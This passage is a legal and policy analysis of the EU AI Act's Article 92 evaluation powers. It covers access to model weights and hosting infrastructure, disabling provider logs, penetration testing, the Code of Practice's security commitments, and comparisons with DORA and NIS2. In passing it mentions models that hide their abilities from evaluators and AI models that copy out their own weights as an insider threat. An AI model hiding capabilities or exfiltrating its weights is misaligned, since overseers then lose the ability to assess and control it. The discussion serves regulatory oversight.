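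Most of this dispute doesn't matter for security testing. To find out whether a thief could reach the weights, an evaluator needs to examine the protections on the storage, and a dummy file can stand in for the weights. However, a thief may be able to reach the real weights through evaluators who have access to the storage. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, a journalist asked a Commission spokesperson how the Commission would secure access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber model, and he promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics. The final regulation requires experts to maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing the experts. CCIA Europe had wanted the Commission to verify the protocols as a strict condition of appointment.

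BSA also objected to the word "modify". It described Article 92 as "an evaluation power, not an intervention power" and feared that experts might alter the behaviour of a live model. The Commission kept "modify" but replaced the draft's nearly meaningless phrase "system state interaction with the model" with a reference to the system state *during* interaction with the model. The new wording suggests changes made as part of an experiment, such as altering the model's standing instructions or internal signals to see how its answers change. The revision only partly met BSA's concern, because evaluators do not have to work on a separate copy of the model.

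Uuk asked for more than the draft offered, including access to versions of a model without its safety restrictions and evaluation periods long enough for complex models. The Commission wrote neither into the regulation, though the clause on employee access probably covers unrestricted versions if staff use them.

### Turning off the logs

A log automatically records who did what on a system and when. The power to have logging disabled is the oddest part of Article 2 to a security specialist, who would normally worry if a system stopped keeping records.

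Uuk supported the power because a provider that watches the Commission's tests could adapt the model to them. If engineers can read every test prompt, they can train the model to answer those prompts well, and the results will be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This is a good reason to hide the content of behavioural tests, but a much weaker reason to hide which account opened which storage folder.

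The objections to infrastructure access are stronger. BSA found "no textual basis in Article 92" for the power and pointed out that a provider without logs cannot verify that evaluators kept to their stated purpose. CCIA Europe argued that disabling logs conflicts with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) and could breach rules enforced by other regulators, such as data protection authorities. The Actuarial Association of Europe raised a problem that should concern the Commission more than providers. Inspectors normally keep an audit trail, and without one the Commission may find it harder to prove what its evaluators did, and so to justify any measure it later imposes.

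The Commission responded by deleting "and remove". A provider may now have to switch logging off temporarily, but the Commission can no longer rely on the text to make it remove the logging software or, perhaps, erase existing records. The draft already contained the main limit, that the Commission may use the power only "to the extent necessary" for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The critics had asked for an agreed logging protocol or a preserved audit trail, but the final text requires neither.

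Using this power to switch off the provider's monitoring would often defeat the purpose of a security evaluation. Evaluators cannot test whether the provider notices an unusual download unless its monitoring is on. Even if monitoring were switched off for only one account with access to the weights, an intruder who found that account could use it to steal them. If anything were taken during the evaluation, it would be hard to show whether the evaluators or an intruder had taken it.

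Logging has to be disabled only "to the extent necessary", so the provider could keep logging and encrypt the logs so that none of its staff could read them until the evaluation ended. If encryption protects confidentiality well enough, disabling the logs isn't necessary and the Commission cannot require it. CCIA Europe's argument about Article 55(1)(d) supports the same conclusion. The regulation cannot override the security duty in the Act, so the Commission should apply Article 2(3) in the way that least damages security.

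### When another company hosts the model

The Commission did not specify whose hosting infrastructure it meant. BSA explained that providers often sell their models through other companies' cloud platforms, model repositories and API gateways, and may have no right to let the Commission into those systems. It asked the Commission to restrict the item to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, and to approach the hosting company directly where an evaluation requires access to other systems, but the Commission did neither.

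The access a provider can give an evaluator depends on its hosting arrangement. If it rents servers and runs the model on them itself, it controls the accounts, permissions and network settings on its side of the contract, and can show them to the evaluator. The evaluator could then see whether too many accounts have access to the weights. The provider can't give access to the cloud company's buildings, or to the software that divides one physical machine among several customers.

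Access is harder to secure when a cloud company runs the model in its own environment and sells access to it, because the provider may not administer the machines that hold the weights. Article 92 obliges only the provider to give access, and Article 91 does not let the Commission send its questions to the cloud company instead. The Commission could ask the provider to use any audit rights in its contract with the cloud company. If the contract contains none, a fine would be difficult to defend, because the provider could not have complied.

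That excuse may weaken with time. Providers negotiate these contracts, and they have known since July 2026 that the Commission may ask for access to hosting infrastructure and that "other constraints" must not impede an evaluation. A court would have less sympathy for a large developer that signs a new hosting contract in 2027 without providing for inspections than for one with an old contract.

A literal reading produces absurd results for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. BSA observed that a single model may run on thousands of systems across the EU while the original provider hosts it nowhere. The provider cannot sensibly be held responsible for all of those systems. The Commission can study the published model without the provider's help, and theft of the weights is not a concern because they are already public. The provider's own release system would be the infrastructure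 worth inspecting, because an intruder there might replace the published files with altered ones.

### Access, inspection and attack

For evaluators, "access to the infrastructure" could mean using the provider's machines to run experiments on the model, inspecting those machines and their settings, or trying to break into the machines.

The item clearly covers experiments. Its supporters seem to have had these in mind, since Uuk defended access to weights and infrastructure together as a way to detect risks in the model, and his evidence concerned models that hide their abilities. Neither he nor BSA, CCIA Europe or the actuaries mentioned a penetration test in their responses. The critics were looking for everything objectionable in Article 2, so their silence suggests that they did not think the wording naturally covered an attack on the servers.

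The regulation gives reasonable support for inspection. It requires access to suit the objectives of the evaluation, which may include checking compliance with the security duty. It also provides for employee-level access. A provider's administrators can see who has permission to read the weights, so an evaluator with the same view could carry out a configuration review. Without the regulation, the Commission would have to base this access on the AI Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools".

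The best argument for going further also starts from employees' access. Some developers employ security testers to attack their own systems. If the Commission may have "all levels of access granted to employees", it might claim the same freedom as those testers. A rule against exploiting weaknesses could then count as a constraint that materially impedes the evaluation, particularly if the evaluation aims to learn whether the defenders would notice an intruder.

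But a security tester's permission to attack is an instruction to do a job, not a level of access. An evaluator given an ordinary engineer's account stays within that access if they find that the account opens the weight storage, but exceeds it if they exploit a software flaw to gain administrator rights. The argument from constraints is also circular, because a ban on attacks impedes an "appropriate evaluation" only if attacks are an appropriate part of the evaluation.

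The power to modify also counts against the attack reading. Intruders usually change the systems they enter, for example by creating accounts or installing tools. The Commission considered where its evaluators might need to change something and named the system state during interaction with the model, but for infrastructure it wrote only "access".

The regulation also has no rules on the scope or hours of a penetration test, who could stop it, or who pays if a customer-facing service goes down. The Commission could set the scope and hours in the "conditions" of an access decision. But the annex specifies even the font size and margins (at least 2.5 cm) of a provider's written reply, so the drafters would probably have written something about simulated attacks if they had meant to authorise them.

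### Could a court strike out the infrastructure item?

A provider that received an access decision could challenge it in court and argue that the rule behind it was invalid. The argument would rest on Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which lawmakers may let the Commission adopt implementing acts where a law needs uniform conditions for implementation. Article 290 provides for a stronger instrument, the delegated act, which can supplement or amend the non-essential parts of a law. The AI Act's lawmakers let the Commission adjust the computing threshold for systemic risk by delegated act, but chose implementing acts for evaluations. The Commission may therefore work out the details of Article 92 without adding to it.

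The Court of Justice explained the limit in 2014 in *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13). The European Parliament had challenged Commission rules on EURES, a network through which national employment services share job vacancies. The Court held that an implementing act must respect the essential general aims of the parent law and be necessary or appropriate for implementing it. The Commission may provide further detail, but it may not amend or supplement the law, even in its non-essential parts. The Court dismissed the case, finding that the Commission had stayed within these limits.

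*Fenix International* (C-695/20), decided in 2023, shows how much an implementing regulation can add and still count as detail. Fenix operates OnlyFans, a platform where subscribers pay creators and the company keeps 20%. Under the EU's VAT directive, an intermediary that acts in its own name counts as the supplier of the service. A Council implementing regulation added a presumption that online platforms act in their own name. A platform that sets the general terms of sale, for instance, cannot rebut it. The British tax authority therefore wanted VAT on the full amount subscribers paid. Fenix argued that the presumption had changed the directive, but the Court held that it only spelled out how the directive's existing rule applied to such platforms.

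These judgments give the Commission a good defence. Article 92(6) requires an implementing act that covers the arrangements and conditions for evaluations. The Act refers to "further" means without naming most of them, and naming some is an ordinary way to provide detail. Even BSA accepted that Article 92(3) is "deliberately open-ended", though it added that the purpose of the evaluation limits it. A list of options, each subject to a test of appropriateness, seems mild compared with the presumption in Fenix, which the company could not rebut and which left it with a large tax bill. Uuk also thought that the list would reduce the risk of long legal battles over access, which is roughly the purpose of implementing acts.

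The provider would reply that Article 92(6) lets the Commission settle *how* to evaluate a model, whereas the infrastructure item changes *what* it may evaluate. Weights are easy to defend as part of the model, and the Act names source code. Infrastructure is harder to defend because the Act treats it as separate from the model. In *Fenix*, the Court read the directive as already covering the platforms in question. Here the Commission would first have to show that infrastructure falls within Article 92(3). CCIA Europe invoked the principle that an implementing regulation cannot extend the powers in its parent law, but it did so against the provision on urgent interim measures. On Article 2, it said only that the access list contrasts strongly with the Act. The Commission kept both provisions.

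The 2012 judgment in *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10) helps the provider if the Commission orders an attack. The Court annulled rules on sea-border patrols that the Council had adopted under powers to supplement an existing law. The rules let border guards stop ships and detain people, and the Court held that only the legislature could authorise such serious interference with fundamental rights. A company's servers have much weaker protection than a person at sea, but the reasoning still applies to some extent, because one would expect Parliament and the Council to have decided openly to allow compulsory break-ins.

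A court may be able to uphold the item by reading it narrowly. EU judges interpret an implementing act consistently with its parent law where the wording allows, and "access to the infrastructure" is vague enough to allow it. They could uphold the item as a route to the model, and perhaps as permission to inspect the systems that protect it, but refuse to extend it to an attack. This seems the most likely outcome. If the Commission wanted a penetration test, it would then need the broadest possible reading of the item, which is also the reading most likely to make it invalid.

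Even if the item were annulled, the Commission could still argue under Article 92(3) that inspecting infrastructure was always an "appropriate technical means", because the list only illustrates what access may include. If the item survives, providers will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen a request for access to their servers. They could still rely on the narrow wording of the provision on fines for refusing access, which an implementing regulation cannot change.

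## The Code of Practice: security reviews that providers commission themselves

A developer can pay a security firm to try to break into the developer's servers without anyone first having to interpret Article 92. Providers can show that they meet the Act's rules on general-purpose models by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that includes tests of roughly this kind. The Commission will therefore often have some account of a provider's own tests before it considers ordering one.

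Independent experts drafted the relevant chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which covers only models with systemic risk. The Commission and the Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which still offers the July 2025 text and mentions no later version. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, discusses how to apply the Code. Its July 2026 meeting covered web crawlers and the monitoring of models after release, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

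### Evaluation and security as separate commitments

The Code of Practice covers model evaluation in Commitment 3, on analysing systemic risks, and explains how to do it in Appendix 3. It covers security separately, in Commitment 6 and Appendix 4. The suggested methods of model evaluation include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. All of them examine the model's behaviour or its effects, not the servers around it.

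The Code also splits the testing of safeguards. Under Appendix 3.3, evaluators test whether people can get around "safety mitigations", such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Measures to stop thieves from copying the weights are "security mitigations", which the provider tests under Appendix 4.5. Samwald and colleagues classed the security tests themselves as mitigations, not evaluations.

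A provider's lawyer could cite this in support of the narrow reading of Article 92, since specialists evidently use "model evaluation" to mean the study of a model's behaviour. This is fair evidence of usage, but it proves little about the Commission's power. The experts finished the Code a year after the legislators adopted the Act. They also followed the layout of Article 55(1), which already separates model evaluation from cybersecurity, so the Code adds little to the argument from the Act itself. Finally, the Code describes what providers should do, whereas Article 92(1)(a) lets the Commission check compliance with every obligation.

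The chapter also gives the Commission an argument, because its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes "vulnerability to model exfiltration" and "lack of appropriate infrastructure security". Investigating systemic risk is the other purpose for which the Commission may evaluate a model, and a signatory would find it awkward to argue that badly protected servers have nothing to do with systemic risk. But the relevance of a risk does not make every method of examining it lawful.

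### Which attackers the provider must resist

Under Measure 6.1, each signatory writes a Security Goal that names the attackers its defences should withstand. Samwald and colleagues set a minimum of two groups:

- Non-state external threats, roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major attack infrastructure already but no existing access to the company.
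- Insider threats, which include disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that copy out their own weights. Accidental leaks count too.

The Code covers state attackers only through the phrase "other expected threat actors", which leaves the provider to judge whom to expect. The provider has to take the model's current and expected capabilities into account, so a company with one of the most capable models would struggle to explain why it expected no interest from foreign intelligence services. But the Code does not require every signatory to withstand state attackers.

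If a security firm imitates a criminal group with a €1 million budget and fails to get in, the result is little evidence of how well the provider could resist a state with far more money and time. The Commission could also decide that the provider's security goal was too low, because the Act requires "adequate" protection regardless of which attackers the provider chose to plan for.

Commitment 6 of the Code does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because nobody gains much by stealing a model when a better one is free. The Act has no such exemption, so Article 55(1)(d) still applies to an exempted model if it carries systemic risk. As open-weight models improve, more closed models will qualify for the exemption, and their providers may then have no security review to show.

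### Reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties

Appendix 4.5 sets out the assurance measures a provider uses to check that its defences meet the Security Goal, and the conditions attached to those measures.

| Measure | What it should check | Conditions in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Independent external security reviews | Whether the security mitigations work | "if internal expertise is inadequate"; "regular"; "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" |
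| Red-teaming | Control of network and physical access, and gaps in security | "frequent"; "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" |
| Bug bounties | The integrity of network software | For "public-facing endpoints"; "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" |
| Personnel integrity testing | Defences against insiders | "periodic" |

The first condition on external reviews is a large loophole, because a provider with a strong security team can conclude that its own expertise is adequate and commission no outside review. This is a strange test, since one reason to hire outsiders is that a team is a poor judge of its own blind spots. The Code is stricter about model evaluation. A signatory must use outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

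Red-teaming here has its older meaning from security, so it can include trying to walk into a data centre. The Code sets no condition about the red-teamers' expertise, and the provider may use its own staff. In a bug bounty, a company pays members of the public to find and report flaws. The Code calls for bug bounties only on public-facing systems, so they would not normally cover the storage that holds the model's weights.

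The phrase "as appropriate" doesn't let a signatory skip red-teaming merely because it is expensive, since the glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The Code doesn't define "regular" or "frequent", however, though it is more precise elsewhere, requiring providers to recheck who and what may access the weights at least every six months.

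Signatories may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective, as long as they justify the change to the AI Office. An "independent external" reviewer must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and must be free to reach its own conclusions. A single paid contract presumably does not amount to dependence, because otherwise no provider could commission an independent review. A firm that earned half its income from the provider would be harder to defend as independent.

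### What the AI Office receives

The main document is the Model Report, which a signatory normally gives the AI Office by the time it places a model on the market. The security part describes the Security Goal, all the mitigations, how they meet the goal, and how far they match outside guidance such as RAND's report on securing model weights. The signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

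A signatory supplies "any available reports" of independent external security reviews with its Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The signatory may have written some of those obligations into its own contract with the testers. The Commission can overcome this limit with a formal request for information, since a private contract probably wouldn't justify refusing to answer one.

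The Code's reporting rules are weaker for security than for model behaviour. A signatory must hand over all relevant results of its model evaluations, with at least five random samples from each, and must explain why if no outside evaluator took part. The Code contains no matching duty to hand over the results of internal red-teaming or to explain the absence of an outside security review. A signatory that relied on its own staff could therefore comply by describing its defences, without sending any test reports.

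Where a report exists, the provider has usually chosen the firm, agreed the scope and paid for the work. The testers may well be honest and skilled, but they can only report on the systems they were allowed to attack, and they may hope to be hired again. But because they have the owner's consent, they can probably go further than the Commission's evaluators could. A provider can authorise months of secret attacks on its live systems to see how it would fare.

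Security reports will probably also be hard to compare across providers, because the Code sets no common scope or format for them. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that differing methods and reporting formats make companies' biological risk evaluations hard to compare.

Board papers on security are another possible source of evidence. Commitment 8 requires that a provider's supervisory board or a similar body receive internal and, where appropriate, external assurance that the company manages systemic risks adequately. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission study of how to interpret that commitment, includes a detailed checklist for allocating these responsibilities. The Commission could ask for the board papers, which may be franker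 than a report written for a regulator.

### OpenAI's published account

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove details that would help an attacker or expose trade secrets.

OpenAI (2026) published one such summary, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. The framework's table of security measures closely follows the headings of the Code's Appendix 4. The company encrypts and monitors model weights, and the access controls it lists include approval by several people. Its own staff and outside assessors check these controls through vulnerability scanning, red-teaming and penetration testing. OpenAI also cites SOC 2 Type II audits and an ISO 27001 certificate.

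These assessments cover different things. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm checks whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification shows that a company manages information security systematically. Neither requires anyone to attempt a theft, so the penetration tests are more relevant evidence of whether a thief could reach the weights. But OpenAI names no testing firm and gives no dates, scope or findings. It discusses insiders but does not specify what kind of outside attacker its defences should resist.

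In an earlier statement that was slightly more specific about the purpose, OpenAI (2025) reported that it used internal and external penetration tests and a bug bounty to protect "training environments and high value algorithmic secrets". Neither document shows that outside testers have attacked the storage where the company keeps its weights. They may have done so, and OpenAI would have good reason not to publish the details. In both documents, OpenAI states that testing happens, but the Commission would need the test reports themselves to judge whether it was any good.

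### When a provider's report is enough

A compliance evaluation is lawful only if there is a gap in the provider's information, so a good report can make an evaluation unlawful as well as unnecessary. To have that effect, the report should cover the systems that hold the weights, and the testers should have imitated the attackers described in the Security Goal. The report should also include the full findings and proof that the provider fixed the serious problems.

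Many reports will fall short in some respect, and the right response depends on how.

| Problem with the report | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|
| The provider sent only a summary | Request the full report |
| The testers found serious flaws, with no proof of repair | Request the proof, then check the repairs if it is unconvincing |
| The provider has since moved the weights to another cloud company | Ask what changed, then evaluate the new arrangement if the old results no longer apply |
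| The scope left out the weight storage | Evaluate that storage, beginning with a configuration review |
| The testers started from outside, although the goal includes insiders | Examine what an ordinary employee's account can reach |

The first two problems show why the Commission should read a provider's report, and ask for any missing documents, before planning its own test. The last two are stronger grounds for an evaluation, because the provider can't supply results from a test that nobody has carried out.

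Even a serious gap does not give the Commission a clearer legal basis for a simulated attack. The Commission could instead invite the provider to commission another test, with the scope agreed in advance and a copy of the report sent directly to the AI Office. The provider would keep control of the attack, and the Commission would get evidence it probably could not have ordered.

### Signatories and everyone else

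In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. An earlier version of the list had 28. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the signatories are small companies to which that chapter may never apply, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how much of frontier AI development the chapter covers.

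Meta declined to sign any part of the Code, which it considered too restrictive, TechInformed reported after the first list of signatories came out. That list included no Chinese companies, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the September 2026 list.

Non-signatories have the same security duty but, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must demonstrate compliance through other means. A non-signatory could use an international security standard or its own set of controls, backed by test results. GovAI noted that the Code still informs the Commission's assessment of these alternatives. A company that had neither commissioned an outside review nor red-teamed its own network would probably have to explain why.

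Signing the Code brings practical advantages. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Some descriptions overstate the benefits, such as the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, which refers to a presumption of compliance. Under Article 55(2), that presumption comes from following harmonised European standards, and Samwald and colleagues wrote that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

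For security tests, the main difference between signatories and non-signatories is probably how much information the Commission has when it begins asking questions. It should already have a signatory's Model Report, and perhaps an outside review. With a non-signatory such as Meta, it may have to request everything, and if the answers lack detail, it could move to an evaluation sooner. The Commission's powers under Article 92 are the same in both cases, and no signatory has agreed in the Code to let the Commission attack its servers.

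## EU laws that order security tests expressly: banks and critical infrastructure

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the EU's largest banks to hire outsiders at least once every three years to attack the computer systems they run on. The NIS2 Directive lets national authorities order security scans and audits of power companies, hospitals, cloud companies and other organisations in critical sectors. Parliament and the Council adopted both laws on 14 December 2022. Eighteen months later they adopted the AI Act, but its Article 92 mentions none of these tests, and a provider's lawyer would argue that the omission was deliberate.

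### Threat-led penetration tests under DORA

DORA requires almost every financial firm to test its own systems. All but the smallest must test every system that supports a critical or important function at least once a year. The law's examples of suitable tests include vulnerability scans, source-code reviews and ordinary penetration tests.

Article 26 adds threat-led penetration tests for a much smaller group of firms. Each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions, such as making payments, and must take place on the live systems behind them. The firm chooses which functions to include, and the authority must validate the choice. Firms must test every three years unless the authority asks them to test more or less often.

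The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which financial firms must be tested. By default, it covers the banks that regulators class as systemically important, the largest insurers and stock exchanges, and the clearing houses and depositories behind securities trading. It also covers any payment company that handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the previous two years. The authority may excuse a firm whose risks don't justify a test, and it may add others, such as a crypto-asset company. The group was kept small because the tests are complex and could crash systems or cause data to be lost, altered or disclosed.

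The authority, which for the most significant banks is the European Central Bank, starts a test by notifying the firm. It appoints a test manager and at least one deputy, approves the main documents, and can block testers who don't meet the rules. A small group of the firm's employees, called the control team, knows about the test and runs it. The control team, not the authority, hires the testers who carry out the attack. It also hires an outside intelligence company to study who would attack the firm and how. The firm's defenders, known as the blue team, normally learn of the test only after the attack is over.

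| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The firm submits a project plan, then a document that defines the scope | 3 months for the plan and 6 for the scope, both counted from the authority's notice |
| Intelligence | The intelligence company proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack | The testers try to reach agreed targets and report progress every week | At least 12 weeks |
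| Reports and replay | Testers and defenders each write a report, then go through the attack together | 4 weeks for the testers' report, 10 for the rest |
| Repair | The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan to fix them | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that the reports are complete |

A firm that used all the time allowed for preparation and reports would need about 14 months to complete a test, even with the shortest permitted attack and instant approvals from the authority.

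When testers get stuck, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network, so that they can spend the remaining weeks on the later steps of the attack. A real intruder might have had a year to find the same way in. If the defenders notice something, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret. In exceptional circumstances, the head of the control team may suspend the test to prevent damage. The testers may not deliberately interrupt critical functions or enter systems outside the scope. Afterwards they must remove any backdoors they installed and delete the passwords they collected.

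An outside test team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in this work and at least two more testers with two years each. The testers must supply five references and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. In exceptional cases, a firm that can't find testers who meet all these criteria may hire others if it takes steps to reduce the extra risk. With the authority's approval, some firms may use their own staff, but they must bring in outsiders for every third test. The most significant banks must always use outsiders.

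Much of a bank's computing takes place on other companies' machines. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, EU law requires its contract with the bank to oblige it to take part in the bank's threat-led tests and cooperate fully. If a test might harm the supplier's other customers, the supplier and the bank can agree on a pooled test, in which the supplier hires the tester and one exercise covers several financial firms.

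### Scans and audits under NIS2

NIS2 is a directive, so each member state has to write its rules into national law, and the details vary. Article 32 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022) lists the minimum powers that national authorities must have over "essential" entities, which are mostly large organisations in the most critical sectors:

- on-site inspections and off-site supervision, including random checks;
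- regular and targeted security audits by an independent body or the authority itself;
- ad hoc audits, for example after a significant incident;
- security scans, based on objective and transparent risk criteria;
- requests for information, documents and evidence, such as the results of earlier audits.

The legislators didn't define a security scan. In ordinary usage, it is an automated check for known flaws rather than an attempt to break in. A separate provision lets national incident-response teams scan an organisation's public-facing systems on their own initiative, provided the scan is non-intrusive and doesn't disturb any service. Article 32 doesn't set these limits on the authority's scans, but it does require the organisation's cooperation "where necessary".

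Penetration tests are not on the list. An authority might treat one as part of a targeted audit, since the directive doesn't prescribe how auditors should work. A member state could also explicitly add them, because the list is only a minimum.

The audited organisation pays for a targeted audit by an independent body, unless the authority decides otherwise for good reason. The authority receives the results and can order the organisation to follow the auditor's recommendations. For "important" entities, the lower tier, the authority acts only when it has evidence or an indication of a breach.

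The testing rules in DORA and the NIS2 Directive seem unchanged since 2022, although both laws are being revised. The August 2026 copy of DORA lists no amendments, and the consolidated NIS2 Directive shows only a correction from 2023. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a separate bill from the one that amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Digital Omnibus would create a single platform for reporting incidents under DORA, NIS2 and other laws, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

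In January 2026, the Commission proposed amending NIS2. In *Easing the NIS2 Burden*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects the proposal to narrow the directive's scope and adjust the intensity of supervision without materially changing the core security duties. The proposal would also extend the directive to operators of submarine data cables, according to Linklaters' *EU to revamp cyber legislation* (2026). According to the European Parliament's summary, organisations could obtain certificates under EU cybersecurity schemes, which might spare some of them an audit.

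### The argument from silence

DORA and NIS2 were about a year old when negotiators wrote the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators had named threat-led penetration tests in DORA and security scans and audits in NIS2. In Article 92 of the AI Act, they named APIs and source code but no security tests. On this argument, they knew the terms for security testing and chose not to use them.

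The AI Act's lack of rules for security tests matters more than its failure to mention them expressly. For banks, the legislators settled who hires the testers, who approves the scope, what insurance the testers need and how suppliers take part, and they told the Commission to regulate the rest in a delegated act. They evidently thought that an attack on live systems needed these rules. It would be surprising if they had meant to permit the same kind of attack on an AI developer, without any rules, through the words "further appropriate technical means".

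DORA is also a poor precedent for an attack by the Commission, because the financial authority only orders the bank to arrange a test, and the bank chooses and instructs the attackers. Neither law expressly allows experts appointed by the Commission to break into a provider's servers against its will.

The Commission's position is closer to that of DORA's Lead Overseer, an EU financial supervisor that oversees a technology supplier designated as critical to the financial sector. Like the Commission under Article 92, it deals directly with a technology company that may be American. Under the text on EUR-Lex, it can demand security audit reports, examine records and question the company's representatives, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover on a supplier that doesn't comply. It can use its powers at premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents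 and the other country's authorities raise no objection. The list of its powers doesn't include penetration tests. So although DORA has two articles on penetration testing, it doesn't expressly let an EU body attack the systems of an unwilling technology company.

The Commission could answer that an omission matters most to a court when legislators have written a closed list. Article 92(3) is open and names no tests. Nobody seriously doubts that evaluators may question a model or run a benchmark on it, though the article mentions neither. NIS2 supports this argument a little, because "audit" is also a general word and the legislators left authorities to work out what an audit involves. But questioning a model is what people ordinarily mean by evaluating it, and an audit of an organisation's security is obviously about security. Breaking into a server is further from the ordinary meaning of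 evaluating a model.

The Commission has a better reply, which is that DORA and Article 92 serve different purposes. DORA places a recurring duty on firms that nobody suspects of anything, and the delegated regulation describes the test as a learning experience. The rules have to be detailed because a bank has to know what to organise. Article 92 is a power to investigate, and legislators often word such powers generally because they can't foresee what a case will require. This explains the contrast with DORA fairly well, but it explains the contrast with NIS2 less well, because Article 32 of NIS2 is also a supervisory power and still specifies the methods. A provider could add that an investigation that may lead to a fine needs clearer legal authority than a learning exercise does.

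Another reply relies on the AI Act's own security duty. Article 55(1)(d) covers the model's physical infrastructure, so the legislators were silent only about how to check the protection, and there must be some way to check it. That is a good reason to let evaluators look at the infrastructure, but it doesn't establish how far they may go. NIS2 also contains a general security duty, and its drafters didn't think that duty alone implied a power to carry out scans and audits.

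The negotiators may also have left penetration tests out of Article 92 by accident. Different committees of Parliament handled the three laws, and the general-purpose chapter was written late and quickly. A court doesn't have to assume that the negotiators compared Article 92 with a banking law and decided against such tests. In November 2023, however, the Council presidency had suggested red-team evaluations, so the idea of simulated attackers had at least come up.

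The argument from silence is weak against a configuration review. DORA's safeguards are for simulated attacks, and NIS2 has no such rules. Under both laws a supervisor can demand records and policies on much simpler conditions, so one wouldn't expect the AI Act to have a special regime for configuration reviews either. The argument is strong against a compulsory attack on live systems, and none of the replies really overcomes it. Its strength is somewhere in between for an announced penetration test on an isolated copy of a system, because such a test avoids most of the danger that led the drafters of the financial rules to include safeguards.

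### Safeguards the Commission would have to write itself

If the Commission ordered a penetration test under Article 92, it would have to put the safeguards in its access decision or in its contract with the experts. The table compares the rules for banks with what the Commission could do.

| Matter | Rule for banks | What the Commission could do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to attack | The bank authorises the testers by contract | Require the provider to authorise the experts in writing, if Article 92 stretches that far |
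| Emergency stop | The head of the control team may suspend the test | Give a named employee of the provider the same right |
| Competence | Minimum years of experience, plus references | Set similar minimums when it appoints the experts |
| Damage | Testers carry insurance against misconduct and negligence | Require the same insurance in the experts' contract |
| Clean-up | Testers remove backdoors and delete stolen passwords | Copy the rule into the decision |
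| Sensitive findings | The authority may ask for reports that leave them out | Let the full report stay with the provider |
| Outside suppliers | Contracts must oblige them to take part | Ask the provider to use whatever contractual rights it has |

Most of these are easy to copy. Permission is harder to copy because an unwilling provider might not sign. The experts would then have only the Commission's decision to rely on, and that might not protect them from prosecution for hacking in the country where the servers are, especially outside the EU.

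An access decision binds only the provider, so the Commission can't use one to solve the supplier problem. DORA reaches suppliers by requiring banks to include the cooperation clause in their contracts before anyone orders a test.

The Commission also cannot fully separate testing from punishment under the AI Act. For bank tests, it strongly encourages financial authorities to keep test managers out of the supervision of the bank they are testing, as long as staffing allows. A successful test ends with an attestation that the bank followed the procedure, whether or not the attackers got in. An evaluation under Article 92(1)(a) is meant to assess compliance, so a successful break-in would be evidence against the provider. The Commission could assign different officials to the test and to any later proceedings, but the provider would still have a strong incentive to limit the test as much as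 possible, while a bank has less reason to do so.

A bank can read the rules years before a test, whereas a provider would learn most of them when it received the Commission's decision. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing standard conditions in advance. This would also make the power more foreseeable, which would matter if a provider challenged it in court.

### Whether AI developers fall under either law

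DORA applies to regulated financial firms such as banks, insurance companies and investment firms, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. Developing a general-purpose model doesn't make a company a regulated financial firm, but a developer can supply technology to a bank. For instance, if a systemically important bank used a model to screen payments and treated this as a critical function, its contract with the developer would have to include the clause on threat-led tests. Some AI developers may therefore already have agreed to undergo simulated attacks.

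Such a test would probably reveal little about the security of model weights. The test would be scoped around the bank's functions, so the testers would look for ways to stop payments or steal the bank's data. They might reach the servers that run the model but would have no particular reason to look for where the master copy of the weights is stored. The findings would go to the bank and its authority, and the AI Office would have to ask the developer for any report it had received.

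NIS2 has no category for AI developers, but it covers some developers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, through their large cloud businesses, because cloud computing is one of the directive's critical sectors. National authorities can order audits of those businesses, which may well use the same infrastructure as the companies' models.

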